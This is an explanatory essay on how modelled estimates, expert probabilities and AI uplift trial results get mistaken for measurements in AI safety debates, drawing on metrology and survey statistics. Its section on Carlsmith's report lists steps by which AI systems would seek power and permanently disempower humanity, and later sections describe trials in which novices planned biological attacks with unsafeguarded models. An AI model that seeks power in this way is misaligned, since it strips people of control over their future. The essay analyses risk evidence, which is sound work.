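# How modelled estimates come to be treated as measurements in AI safety arguments

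## What makes a number a measurement

A thermometer reading of 23 °C comes from an instrument placed in the room. No instrument can measure the yearly chance of a reactor accident that has never happened, so engineers calculate a figure, such as one in a million, from what they know about pumps, valves and operators and what they assume about the rest. Many numbers in arguments about the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) are closer to the reactor figure than to the thermometer reading. They include experts' probabilities of a catastrophe, estimates of how much AI helps people with a task, and forecasts from fitted curves. Readers can make the mistake of treating such estimates as measurements, or of rejecting them because they were not measured.

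A *measurement* is a value obtained by interacting with the thing measured, through a procedure calibrated against a reference, with a stated uncertainty. A *modelled estimate*, such as the reactor figure, is a value that depends substantially on assumptions or judgement as well as on data. An *elicited probability* is the probability a person gives when asked how likely they think something is, and it depends almost entirely on judgement. The *provenance* of a number is the record of where it came from: the question, the data, the model, the assumptions, the range and the author.

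*Calibration* has two meanings. For instruments, IAS's *Calibration lab definitions* (2022), a glossary from an accreditation body for laboratories, repeats the standard two-step definition. The laboratory first works out how the instrument's indications relate to the values of a measurement standard, including the uncertainties in both, and then uses that relation to turn later indications into results. For forecasters, calibration means that stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If it rains on about 70 of every 100 days to which a forecaster gave a 70% chance of rain, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. A laboratory can calibrate a thermometer before anyone relies on it, but a forecaster's calibration can be checked only after the outcomes of many forecasts are known.

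### From a guess to a reading

UKAS's *The expression of uncertainty and confidence in measurement* (2024), a guide from the United Kingdom's accreditation service for laboratories, starts with a person who guesses that a room is at 23 °C, "give or take a couple of degrees". This is already an estimate with a range, and the 2022 edition points out that it is not a pure guess, since the person may have sat in similar rooms whose temperature they knew.

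A thermometer improves on this, but working out by how much takes some effort. In the guide's example, someone takes five readings: 23.0, 23.4, 23.1, 23.6 and 22.9 °C. The mean is 23.2 °C and the standard deviation, *s*, is 0.2915 °C. Scatter alone gives the mean an uncertainty of *s*/√*n*, or 0.2915/√5, which is about 0.13 °C.

Scatter is only one source of error. The thermometer may have drifted since its last calibration. The laboratory may have checked it at 20 °C and 25 °C but not at 23 °C, and so have to interpolate. A display that moves in steps of 0.1 °C rounds the reading by up to 0.05 °C either way, and the hand holding the thermometer may warm it. To account for these errors, the laboratory writes a measurement model, *Y* = *f*(*X*₁, …, *X*ₙ), in which *Y* is the quantity being measured and each *X* is something that influences the result. It then calculates the uncertainty of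 *Y* from the uncertainties of the *X*s.

According to UKAS, the first question is what exactly the person is trying to measure. The temperature at one desk and the average over the room are different quantities. Until the person chooses one, they can't judge how much the hand, the draught or the position of the thermometer matters.

### Traceability

We can check a thermometer against a more accurate one, and that one against another that is more accurate still. Metrologists, who study measurement, call the property that a result gains from such comparisons *metrological traceability*. Their common dictionary is the *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (VIM), which eight international organisations maintain through the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM). According to its entry 2.41, a result is traceable when a "documented unbroken chain of calibrations" ties it to a reference,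 with each calibration adding to the uncertainty.

In this definition, the reference can be the practical realisation of a unit, a measurement standard or, for some quantities, a measurement procedure, and its specification has to include when the laboratory used it. "Unbroken" means that every instrument in the chain has been calibrated against the one above it. Where a result depends on several inputs, each input needs its own chain, although the JCGM lets laboratories spend less effort on inputs that contribute little. For "documented", the international body for laboratory accreditation looks for a written procedure, a written uncertainty, accredited competence and set intervals between calibrations. The last clause means that uncertainty accumulates, so the office thermometer's uncertainty includes some from every comparison between it and the national standard. The US National Institute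 of Standards and Technology (NIST) has adopted the same definition and leaves other organisations to establish the chain for their own results.

The JCGM warns that a metrologically traceable result may still be too uncertain for its purpose, and that somebody may still have made a mistake. It also notes that people use the bare word "traceability" for the history of a sample or a document, a sense close to provenance. A modelled estimate can have excellent provenance without metrological traceability. For example, every assumption behind a reactor accident probability can be written down and signed, but there is no standard accident probability to compare it with.

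### Every measurement uses a model

Assumptions alone don't distinguish estimates from measurements, because the metrologists' own definition of measurement allows for them. The JCGM's entry *2.1 measurement* describes a process of "experimentally obtaining" values that one can reasonably attribute to a quantity. This includes counting and, since an annotation of 2013, procedures that use models and calculations based on theory. The draft fourth edition of ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026) keeps the definition unchanged.

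*Measurement in Science*, Eran Tal's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains why measurement needs models. An instrument gives an *indication*, such as the height of a mercury column. The *outcome* is the claim about the world that someone infers from it, such as a temperature with its uncertainty. That inference requires assumptions about the instrument, the surroundings and the statistics of the noise. For instance, a measuring rod lengthens as it warms, so a careful length measurement includes a correction from an equation for thermal expansion, whose constants are also uncertain. Two people who model the process differently can infer different outcomes from the same indications. More theory often helps, because physical measurements tend to become more accurate as the model behind them becomes less idealised. Tal's *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*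 (2013) describes a decade of scholarship on how measurement relates to modelling.

A measurement can also involve judgement. Under the JCGM's entry *2.29 Type B evaluation of measurement uncertainty*, a laboratory may base part of a stated uncertainty on limits that it has "deduced through personal experience".

In *A Vast Machine*, the historian Paul Edwards (2010) extends the argument from a single instrument to the whole planet. No single instrument measures the Earth's temperature, so scientists combine records from many stations. Those stations changed their instruments, sites and observing habits over the decades, and scientists can combine their records only by modelling how each change affected the readings. Edwards writes that "without models, there are no data", in response to people who wanted to wait for real data before they believed in global warming. At the time, the various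 reconstructions had converged on about 0.75 °C of warming since 1900, and all of them relied on models.

This probably doesn't make everything a measurement, and an example from weather science helps show the difference. A *reanalysis* estimates past weather, including at places that had no thermometer, by combining the available observations with a simulation's forecast for the same moment. Parker (2016), in *Reanalyses and Observations*, considers four ways such estimates might differ from ordinary observations: the role of inference, the reliance on forecasts, the ill-posed problem involved (one in which the data alone do not fix a single answer), and how well people understand the errors. Parker argues that the last is the most significant. On this view, a number that depends heavily on a model can still be similar in kind to a thermometer reading, provided that people know how wrong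 it tends to be.

### Three tests for placing a number

If the line is one of degree, a reader needs some way to place a number along it. Three tests are useful.

One way to test how far data constrain a number is to replace an assumption with another that a reasonable person might have made, and see how much the number changes. For rare events, the constraint can also be calculated. Suppose an event has not happened in *n* years, and that its chance *p* is the same every year and independent of other years. The probability of that record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, so at 95% confidence the record rules out only annual chances above about 3/*n*. A thousand years without the event rule out chances above about 0.3% a year. Supporting a figure of one in a million a year from the record alone would take about three million years of operation without the event,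 so a figure that low comes mostly from a model.

One test of whether a number is a measurement is whether an independent method could contradict it. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry borrows an example from Allan Franklin and colleagues, in which someone uses a mercury thermometer to test whether objects expand when heated. Because the thermometer works only if mercury expands, the experimenter avoids circularity by calibrating it against a constant-volume gas thermometer, which does not rely on the law of thermal expansion and could have disagreed. Methods that share a bias can agree closely and all be wrong, so agreement among ten experts who have read the same three papers does not count as confirmation by ten independent methods.

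One test of whether a number is a measurement is whether anyone has checked its error against outcomes. Weather forecasters face this check daily. The economist Marcel Boumans argues that macroeconomic models can serve as measuring instruments in so far as economists can test them against known and stable facts. A forecast for the end of the century cannot have passed such a check yet, so people can at most try the same method on questions whose answers are already known.

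An imaginary town with a flood wall illustrates four kinds of number. The river has come over the wall in three of the past 50 years, which is a *count*. From this, a statistician derives a *statistical estimate* of a 6% chance of this happening in any year, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 17%. Hydrologists simulate what would happen if a planned suburb replaced the meadows upstream and get 9% per year, which is a *model output*. An engineer is asked how likely the wall is to collapse next year without any flood and answers 2%, which is a *judgement*.

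| Number | Hold of the data | Independent method | Check against outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count: 3 years in 50 | Almost complete, once "over the wall" has a definition | Newspapers, insurance claims | A recount exposes mistakes |
| Statistical estimate: 6% a year | Strong, if coming years resemble past ones | Records from similar rivers | Gradual, as new years arrive |
| Model output: 9% a year | Partial: real rainfall, assumed run-off | A different kind of flood model | Possible on suburbs already built |
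| Judgement: 2% next year | Hard to see from outside | An engineer with other experience | Only through the engineer's record on other questions |

The numbers are ordered from most to least like a measurement, but the order describes typical cases, and individual numbers can be exceptions. The judgement of a forecaster with thousands of checked forecasts deserves more trust than the output of an untested model. A count can also be poor if the people counting disagree about what to include.

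### Frequency and degree of belief

The town's 6% and the engineer's 2% are both probabilities, but they need not mean the same thing. The 6% can express a *frequency*, meaning that over a long run of similar years, the river would come over the wall in about six of every hundred. The 2% expresses a *degree of belief*, which is how strongly the engineer expects a collapse given what they know. An event that can happen only once has no long run, so its probability is most naturally read as a degree of belief.

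Metrologists have the same disagreement about ordinary laboratory results. For example, a result might state that an object's mass is 20 ± 1 grams with a probability of 68%. On the classical reading, about 68% of the intervals that this procedure yields will contain the true mass. On the Bayesian reading, one should be 68% confident, given the evidence, that this particular interval contains it. *Disentangling Classical and Bayesian Approaches to Uncertainty Analysis* argues that the supplements to the metrologists' standard guide on uncertainty are fundamentally Bayesian and therefore conflict with the guide itself.

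Specialists still disagree about how to define measurement uncertainty. The minutes in JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026) describe a proposal to define it as the "doubt about the value of the measurand" (the quantity one set out to measure) that remains after measuring. Of roughly 450 people who gave a view at a webinar in July 2025, two thirds were in favour, though half also wanted more justification. The committee's two working groups could not agree, and the draft vocabulary kept the older, mathematical definition. If specialists in measurement can seriously consider defining uncertainty as doubt, it seems too quick to dismiss a probability merely because it reports a belief, since one can still ask how well calibrated the believer is.

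### What a number can lose when someone quotes it

Metrologists normally state a result as a value together with its uncertainty. The JCGM's entry *2.9 measurement result* allows the value to stand alone if the uncertainty is negligible for the purpose at hand. Someone who quotes a modelled estimate can rarely say that, and the range is only one of five things that can drop away:

- The question it answers. The engineer gave 2% for a collapse without a flood, next year. "A 2% risk from the wall" could mean almost anything.
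- Its range. An interval from 1% to 17% becomes "6%", and the reader cannot tell that the record covers only 50 years.
- Its conditions. The 9% applies if the town builds the suburb. Without the "if", it turns into a prediction.
- Its model. A reader who does not know that the 9% came from a simulation has no reason to ask what the hydrologists assumed about run-off.
- Its author. "Experts put the risk at 2%" conceals that there was one engineer, and with the name goes any chance of looking up that engineer's record.

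Recovering the circumstances behind a measurement after the fact is slow work, a difficulty Edwards calls *metadata friction*. Climate scientists who wanted to use old weather records had to find out how they were made, sometimes down to individual readings, and could discover that stations had moved, standards had been misapplied or logbooks had been faked.

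## Probabilities asked of experts

To estimate a probability of extinction from expert opinion, researchers choose whom to ask, write a question, define the catastrophe and the years to cover, and combine the replies into one figure. Each of these choices, as well as who replies, can change the figure substantially even if no one has learned anything new about AI.

Experts' probabilities are hard to compare when they cover different periods or depend on different conditions. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, notes two personal estimates by researchers. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of human extinction at about 50% without giving a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years, provided that there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The higher figure doesn't necessarily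 mean that Williams is more worried. If he thought such measures were as likely as not and would remove nearly all of the risk, his overall figure for the three years would be about 35%.

Surveys also differ in the event whose probability experts estimate. Some cover extinction, some add permanent loss of control over humanity's future, and some cover the death of a tenth of the world's people, which humanity could survive.

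The estimates also depend on who is asked. In February 2026, 59 attendees of a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Broader surveys of AI researchers have usually had medians of 5% to 10% for similar outcomes. People who think the risk is high are more likely to work on it, and people who work on it have spent longer on the arguments, so the gap could reflect selection, knowledge or both. Readers' guesses about why *Existential risk from AI survey results* had higher answers than three earlier surveys included chance, people's tendency to give lower figures when their names are attached, and respondents' knowledge that the organiser worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction.

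### Turning many answers into one

Suppose five experts answer 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. The mean is 13.2% and the median, the middle answer, is 5%.

A third method uses *odds*, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't: *o* = *p*/(1 − *p*). An answer of 50% has odds of 1, and 10% has odds of 1/9. To pool *n* answers, one multiplies their odds, takes the *n*th root and converts the result back to a probability with *p* = *o*/(1 + *o*). For the five experts, this method, the *geometric mean of odds*, gives 3.5%.

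| Answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 50% | 13.2% | 5% | 3.5% |
| The highest answer rises to 90% | 21.2% | 5% | 5.3% |
| The lowest answer falls to one in a million | 13.2% | 5% | 0.9% |

The mean depends heavily on the highest answers and barely changes if the lowest answer is one in a million rather than one in a thousand. The geometric mean of odds changes substantially between those two cases, and a single answer of zero makes it zero. The median stays the same in all three cases, which limits the influence of extreme answers, whether they are wild or informed.

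The mean is the appropriate figure if you think one of the five is right but have no idea which. The geometric mean of odds is convenient because it doubles if new evidence doubles everyone's odds. Cooke's method gives more weight to experts who do well on questions with known answers. None of these reasons establishes which pooled figure is closest to the truth, so a report that gives "the experts' estimate" without naming the method omits a choice that can change the figure by a factor of four even in the first row.

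Organisers sometimes report the share of respondents whose answers are at or above a threshold instead. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that 40% of the national security professionals surveyed put at least a 5% chance on an AI catastrophe killing 10 million people by 2050. Answers of 5% and 95% count equally towards that 40%.

In a *Delphi* study, experts answer in several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. MIT Sloan describes a three-round study of AI risks from late 2025, in which all the experts answered anonymously about the next five years. Anonymity reduces the pressure to agree with a famous colleague. Experts can still move towards the group's answers only because they have seen them, so a narrower spread at the end is weak evidence that the group has come closer to the truth.

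### The AI Impacts surveys

The best-known figures come from surveys of AI researchers that Katja Grace led at AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In 2022 the group contacted about 4,271 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 738 replied, some only in part. Of those who answered, 48% gave at least a 10% chance that the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence would be extremely bad, with human extinction as the example. The median answer was 5%, the same as in 2016.

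The 2023 survey drew 2,778 respondents from authors at six venues, a response rate of about 15%. Different respondents received different versions of the extinction question:

| What AI Impacts asked about in 2023 | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
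| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems causes it | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are two to three times the medians, so a minority of high answers raises them considerably. In the last row, the median for extinction through loss of control is twice the median for extinction from AI by any route. The first can't be more likely than the second, which includes it. Separate groups answered the two questions, so no respondent contradicted themselves, but apparently a few words that suggest a mechanism can raise the answers. In the comments on *AI Impacts Survey*, a reader attributed part of the differences between versions to the 100-year limit, but found it far-fetched that much of the risk lies more than a century away.

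Some researchers objected to the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich points out that some questions assume people will eventually build AI that can do every task, which not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam later regretted taking part because the survey asked about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism".

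Non-response is a more serious problem for the headline share than the wording is. Suppose that all 738 respondents in 2022 had answered the question. The share of everyone contacted who would answer 10% or more would be about 8% if all the people who didn't reply would have answered below 10%, and about 91% if they would all have answered 10% or more. The true share is probably far from both extremes, but it is 48% only if 48% of the people who didn't reply would also have answered 10% or more.

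All of these answers predate the AI systems of the past three years. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November on a new survey of AI researchers, more than half of whom favour slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. This result shows what researchers want governments and companies to do. It can't be converted into a probability, because one person might favour a slowdown at a 1% risk of extinction and another might oppose it at 20%.

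### What a survey measures

A measurement requires some interaction with the thing measured. A well-run survey can measure what researchers believe, because surveyors ask them a fixed question and can state how far the result might be off. The survey involves no interaction with the hazard itself, so it is a mistake to treat the result as a measurement of the hazard.

A larger survey can measure researchers' opinions more precisely, but it can't show whether those opinions are correct. If 45% of 2,778 randomly chosen researchers give at least a 10% chance of extinction, the 95% margin of error on that share is 1.96 × √(0.45 × 0.55/2778), or about 1.9 percentage points. Surveying four times as many people would halve the margin.

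The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* is unusually clear that its survey answers are valuable for showing how researchers perceive risk, rather than for predicting what will happen. The team asked more than 4,000 researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?"

The opinions may still be useful evidence about the hazard. Researchers know how the systems work and have often seen them fail, and their opinions carry some information if they respond to such facts. How much weight to give them depends on how closely opinions of this kind have matched outcomes before, which a larger survey doesn't show.

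### Whether argument closes the gap

In 2022 the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to test whether well-informed people's opinions would converge if they had time and a financial incentive to argue. The 169 participants included experts on AI and other dangers, and *superforecasters*, who had outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, mostly on geopolitics. Over several months, they forecast alone, then in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and could earn money for persuading others. Forecasters cannot be paid for correctly predicting extinction, so the organisers also used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say.

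*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) reports the results for extinction from AI by 2100. The AI experts' median was 3%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three quarters of them gave 1% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor stress that a high expert estimate is at least 100 times a low superforecaster estimate, but the medians differ by a factor of about eight.

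The tournament's report concluded that "few minds were changed", even among the most active participants. In a follow-up, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly and had them look for questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. At the end, the median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% in the sceptical group. For a broader set of terrible outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, the worried group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to be about how fast the world can change, and arguments about AI alone are unlikely to resolve that.

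When two groups' estimates are this far apart, the pooled figure depends mostly on how many people from each group the organisers invited.

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel every month. The panel, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), includes computer scientists, economists, technologists and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the survey wave of May and June 2026. In this wave, a catastrophe meant the death, within five years, of more than 10% of the people alive at the start. The experts gave separate answers for slow AI progress by 2030, which would leave AI a capable assistant, and for rapid progress, in which AI would match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

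| Experts' median for a catastrophe caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute summarises this as a roughly fivefold increase. That fits 2050 and 2100, but the ratio for 2030 is more than twelve. The panel also estimated the probability of a much smaller harm, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median was 70% among superforecasters, 62% among experts and 35% among the public, so superforecasters evidently don't give low probabilities to everything about AI.

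Anyone who wants a single figure from the table has to weight the scenarios. The panel's launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, reported that the average expert gave rapid progress by 2030 a 23% chance. A reader objected that this misreported the answers because, as they understood it, the question asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best description. If the reader is right, 23% is the average forecast of the share who will choose the rapid scenario, and a panellist who is certain that progress will be moderate could still give that answer.

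### Estimates built by multiplying steps

Instead of asking for one large probability, a forecaster can divide the catastrophe into steps. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did this in a 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which covers the period to 2070. He gave each claim a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold:

1. People will be able to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their situation: 65%.
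2. There will be strong incentives to build and use them: 80%.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but are still attractive to use: 40%.
4. Some of these systems will seek power in ways that do very great damage: 65%.
5. This will grow until humanity has permanently lost power: 40%.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe: 95%.

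The product is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

The probability that several things all happen equals the probability of the first, times that of the second given the first, and so on, even if the steps aren't independent. The accuracy of an estimate made this way depends on whether a person can judge those conditional probabilities. The usual failure is that people don't fully imagine that the earlier steps have happened, and they avoid answers close to 100%, so the product comes out too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, named this the *multiple-stage fallacy*. In a well-known example from August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave him about even odds at each, and put his chance of winning it at 2%. But a candidate who has cleared four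 hurdles is probably stronger than we thought, and should get better than even odds at the fifth.

The method can also give estimates that are too high. A detailed story is easy to imagine, which can make it seem more likely than it is, and omitting a necessary step amounts to treating it as certain. The product estimates the probability of only one route to catastrophe.

Small differences between readers' estimates for each step also accumulate. A reader who finds each of the first five steps a fifth more likely than Carlsmith did gets about 13%, and one who finds each a fifth less likely gets 1.7%. Reviewers' estimates ranged much more widely, from 0.00002% (the philosopher David Thorstad) to more than 77% (Nate Soares, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). The decomposition did little to produce agreement, but it made the disagreement easier to locate, because two readers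 can compare their six numbers and see where they disagree, which they can't do with a single 5% from a survey.

### Should such probabilities inform policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's number is not enough to make a government's restrictions legitimate, at least when the risk is extinction, because the government owes a justification to the people it restricts. Car insurers can base their estimates on past frequencies, but nothing in the past resembles extinction from AI closely enough. Scientists can use theory to extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to rare large ones, but there is no comparable theory of technological progress and its control. The remaining basis for an estimate is the forecaster's judgement, which we might trust if the forecaster has a good record.

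Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that nobody could use a track record to detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates rare events. In their thought experiment, forecaster F always gives the true probability of an event. Forecaster G does the same, except that G never gives a probability below 1%. The two forecast different sets of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For a 95% chance that F outscores G, each would need to make roughly a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic scoring rule, or roughly a trillion under the Brier score, which uses squared errors.

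These numbers are large mostly because F and G forecast different events, so luck outweighs the small difference in their skill. If they forecast the same events, most of the luck cancels out, and about a hundred thousand questions are enough under either rule. If all the questions concern events with a true chance below 1%, about a thousand are enough under the logarithmic rule. Bigger errors show up with even fewer questions. Someone who gives 1% to each of 300 independent events should expect about three of them to happen, but if the true chance of each is one in a million, almost certainly none will.

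So it is possible, with effort, to identify people who overestimate the probability of rare events in general. But the lack of similar cases is still a problem. A forecaster who does well on rare events in banking or aviation may still be badly wrong about AI, and there aren't 300 independent AI catastrophes to test forecasters on.

They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. This is plausible, but they set aside reasons the estimates might be too low, partly because they think those who want restrictions carry the burden of proof. That is a political position, and it doesn't show whether the estimates are too high or too low.

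Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting platform Metaculus and before that at the Forecasting Research Institute, replied that everyone who takes a side in this debate is already estimating. Narayanan and Kapoor call for policies that help even if the risk is "negligible", and say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. Hickman asks by how much. People understand such words very differently, whereas a number can be compared with other numbers and sometimes with events. Her example is Metaculus's forecast of a Russian invasion of Ukraine, which was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, two weeks before the invasion, while newspapers were still publishing confident articles that Russia would invade and that it wouldn't.

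The Ukraine case shows that forecasts of unusual events can follow the evidence. It is weaker support for forecasts of extinction, because the invasion question had a deadline within about a year and troops were visibly gathering. Hickman also regards it as an advantage that a repeated tournament might give different numbers, since changes over time are informative. That is true if new evidence caused the changes, but the AI Impacts results show that different wording can also cause them. A repeated tournament therefore needs to ask the same question of much the same people each time, as a standing panel does.

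Another of her examples supports her case in a way she may not have intended. She imagines someone who puts existential risk from AI at one in a million, gives a 1% chance to a huge AI-enabled cyberattack, and would raise that first estimate to one in a thousand after such an attack. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of ending up at one in a thousand already contributes one in a hundred thousand, ten times the original estimate. To be consistent, the person could raise the estimate to at most one in ten thousand. Nobody could have found the mistake if the person had gone from "extremely unlikely" to "very unlikely".

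On the evidence so far, Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a median of 3% or 0.38% can't justify a restriction on its own, and Hickman is right that refusing to state a probability leaves an unstated estimate that nobody can inspect. A reader's comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raises a problem for both sides. A forecast of extinction normally includes the forecaster's guess about what governments and companies will do to prevent it. An official who decides from a low figure that no action is necessary may be relying on people who gave a low figure because they expected officials to act. To inform that decision, forecasters would have to give two probabilities, one with the policy and one without it.

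## Estimates of how much AI helps people

*Uplift is how much better or faster people do a task with AI than without it.* To study it, researchers divide volunteers at random into two groups, give one group an AI system and the other only the internet, and compare their scores on the same task. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups comes either from the AI or from chance. Researchers can create both situations, with AI and without it, whereas a forecaster who gives one probability with a policy and another without it has to imagine at least one of the two.

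Researchers who study dangerous uses of AI can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they set a *proxy task*, such as writing a plan or carrying out harmless laboratory procedures. A trial can measure how much AI helps people with the proxy task, but any claim about real attacks needs further assumptions.

### Ratios and differences

Suppose that 5 of 100 people succeed at a task without AI, and 10 of another 100 succeed with it. AI doubles the success rate, raising it by five percentage points. The rate would also double if it rose from 0.1% to 0.2%, or from 40% to 80%, so a reader needs the percentage-point difference to work out how many more people would succeed. In the first example, if 1,000 people tried the task, AI would add about 50 successes.

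With so few successes, luck matters a great deal. The table gives approximate 95% intervals for the same two success rates in groups of different sizes.

| People per group | Successes without and with AI | Ratio | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 and 2 | 0.2 to 20 | −11 to 21 |
| 100 | 5 and 10 | 0.7 to 5.6 | −2 to 12 |
| 1,000 | 50 and 100 | 1.4 to 2.8 | 3 to 7 |

Only the largest trial rules out the possibility that AI makes no difference.

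*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on computer-based biology problems, with and without large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. It reports that novices with LLMs were 4.16 times more accurate, and that accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. But 17% is only about 3.4 times 5%. The 4.16 is probably an odds ratio, because the interval given with it is for an odds ratio and the odds rose about fourfold. When AI helps, an odds ratio is always larger than the ratio of the success rates. A later review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), repeats "4.16 times more accurate" in a sentence that gives neither percentage.

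Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found AI makes non-experts almost five times more likely to write feasible protocols for recreating a virus. Without the starting rate, a reader can't tell whether that means a rise from 1% to 5% or from 15% to 75%.

### Trials with written plans

In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than its earlier models had, based partly on evidence from a small uplift trial. According to the model's safety report, groups of 8 to 10 people spent up to two days drafting a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The average score was 25% ±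 13% in the control group and 63% ± 13% with Claude Opus 4, an uplift of 2.53 times, or 38 percentage points. A less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, gave an uplift of 1.70 times.

Anthropic had judged that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. The trial's result of 2.53 was below the lower threshold, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out the need for stricter safeguards. The small size of the trial supports that caution, because the 95% interval for the ratio includes 2.8 on either reading of the "±". The interval runs from roughly 1.8 to 3.6 if the "±" is a standard deviation among nine people, and from roughly 1.4 to 4.4 if it is already a 95% margin of error.

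The ratio also depends heavily on the control group's score. If that group had averaged 15%, the same 63% would have been an uplift of 4.2 times. Because no plan can score above 100%, the control average of 25% limits the ratio to 4, so no model could have reached the upper threshold of 5 in this trial.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company adopted the safeguards as a precaution and had not determined that the model required them. The safeguards therefore don't prove a dangerous level of uplift, and the model can't be assumed safe just because 2.53 is less than 2.8.

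Few companies had published anything comparable. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) lists a trial for only one of seven AI developers, Anthropic.

Later trials differ in what they score and what they compare. For *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had non-experts plan chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks with and without an AI model. Experts who did not know which plans were written with AI rated the plans' accuracy and completeness, and estimated each stage's probability of success. The trial therefore partly measures how much AI changes experts' opinions of a plan, expressed as probabilities. The researchers confirmed a material uplift only for radiological attacks. They also describe an earlier experiment by the research organisation RAND,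 using AI from the summer of 2023, which found no statistically significant difference between plans written with and without AI.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial that tested whether an unreleased version of Beam helped novices more than another model, Kimi K3, did. The result was not statistically significant, and the developer used it as one input to its assessment of the release. A trial like this can show whether Beam would add to the help people can get from Kimi K3, but not how much either model adds to the help they can get from the internet, so the trial's uplift figure is not comparable with Anthropic's.

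### A trial in a laboratory

A good written plan may be of little use to someone who can't do the laboratory work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with staff of Los Alamos National Laboratory, says that the main barrier for untrained people is often a lack of skill rather than knowledge. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that the company ran a pilot with eight people in 2024 and saw no uplift, but that everyone did surprisingly well, including those without AI.

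*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest such trial, held in the summer of 2025 at Active Site, a research non-profit. Over eight weeks, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked in 39 four-hour sessions. About half could use only the internet. The others could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety filters. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

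The main outcome, which the researchers chose in advance, was the share of people who completed three core tasks that together represented the work of producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by about 2.6. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, that group would have had the higher success rate.

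Hong and colleagues planned the trial for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. After seeing how few people had finished, they fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks and allowed for differences between tasks and between participants. They estimated from this model that AI makes success at a "typical" task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

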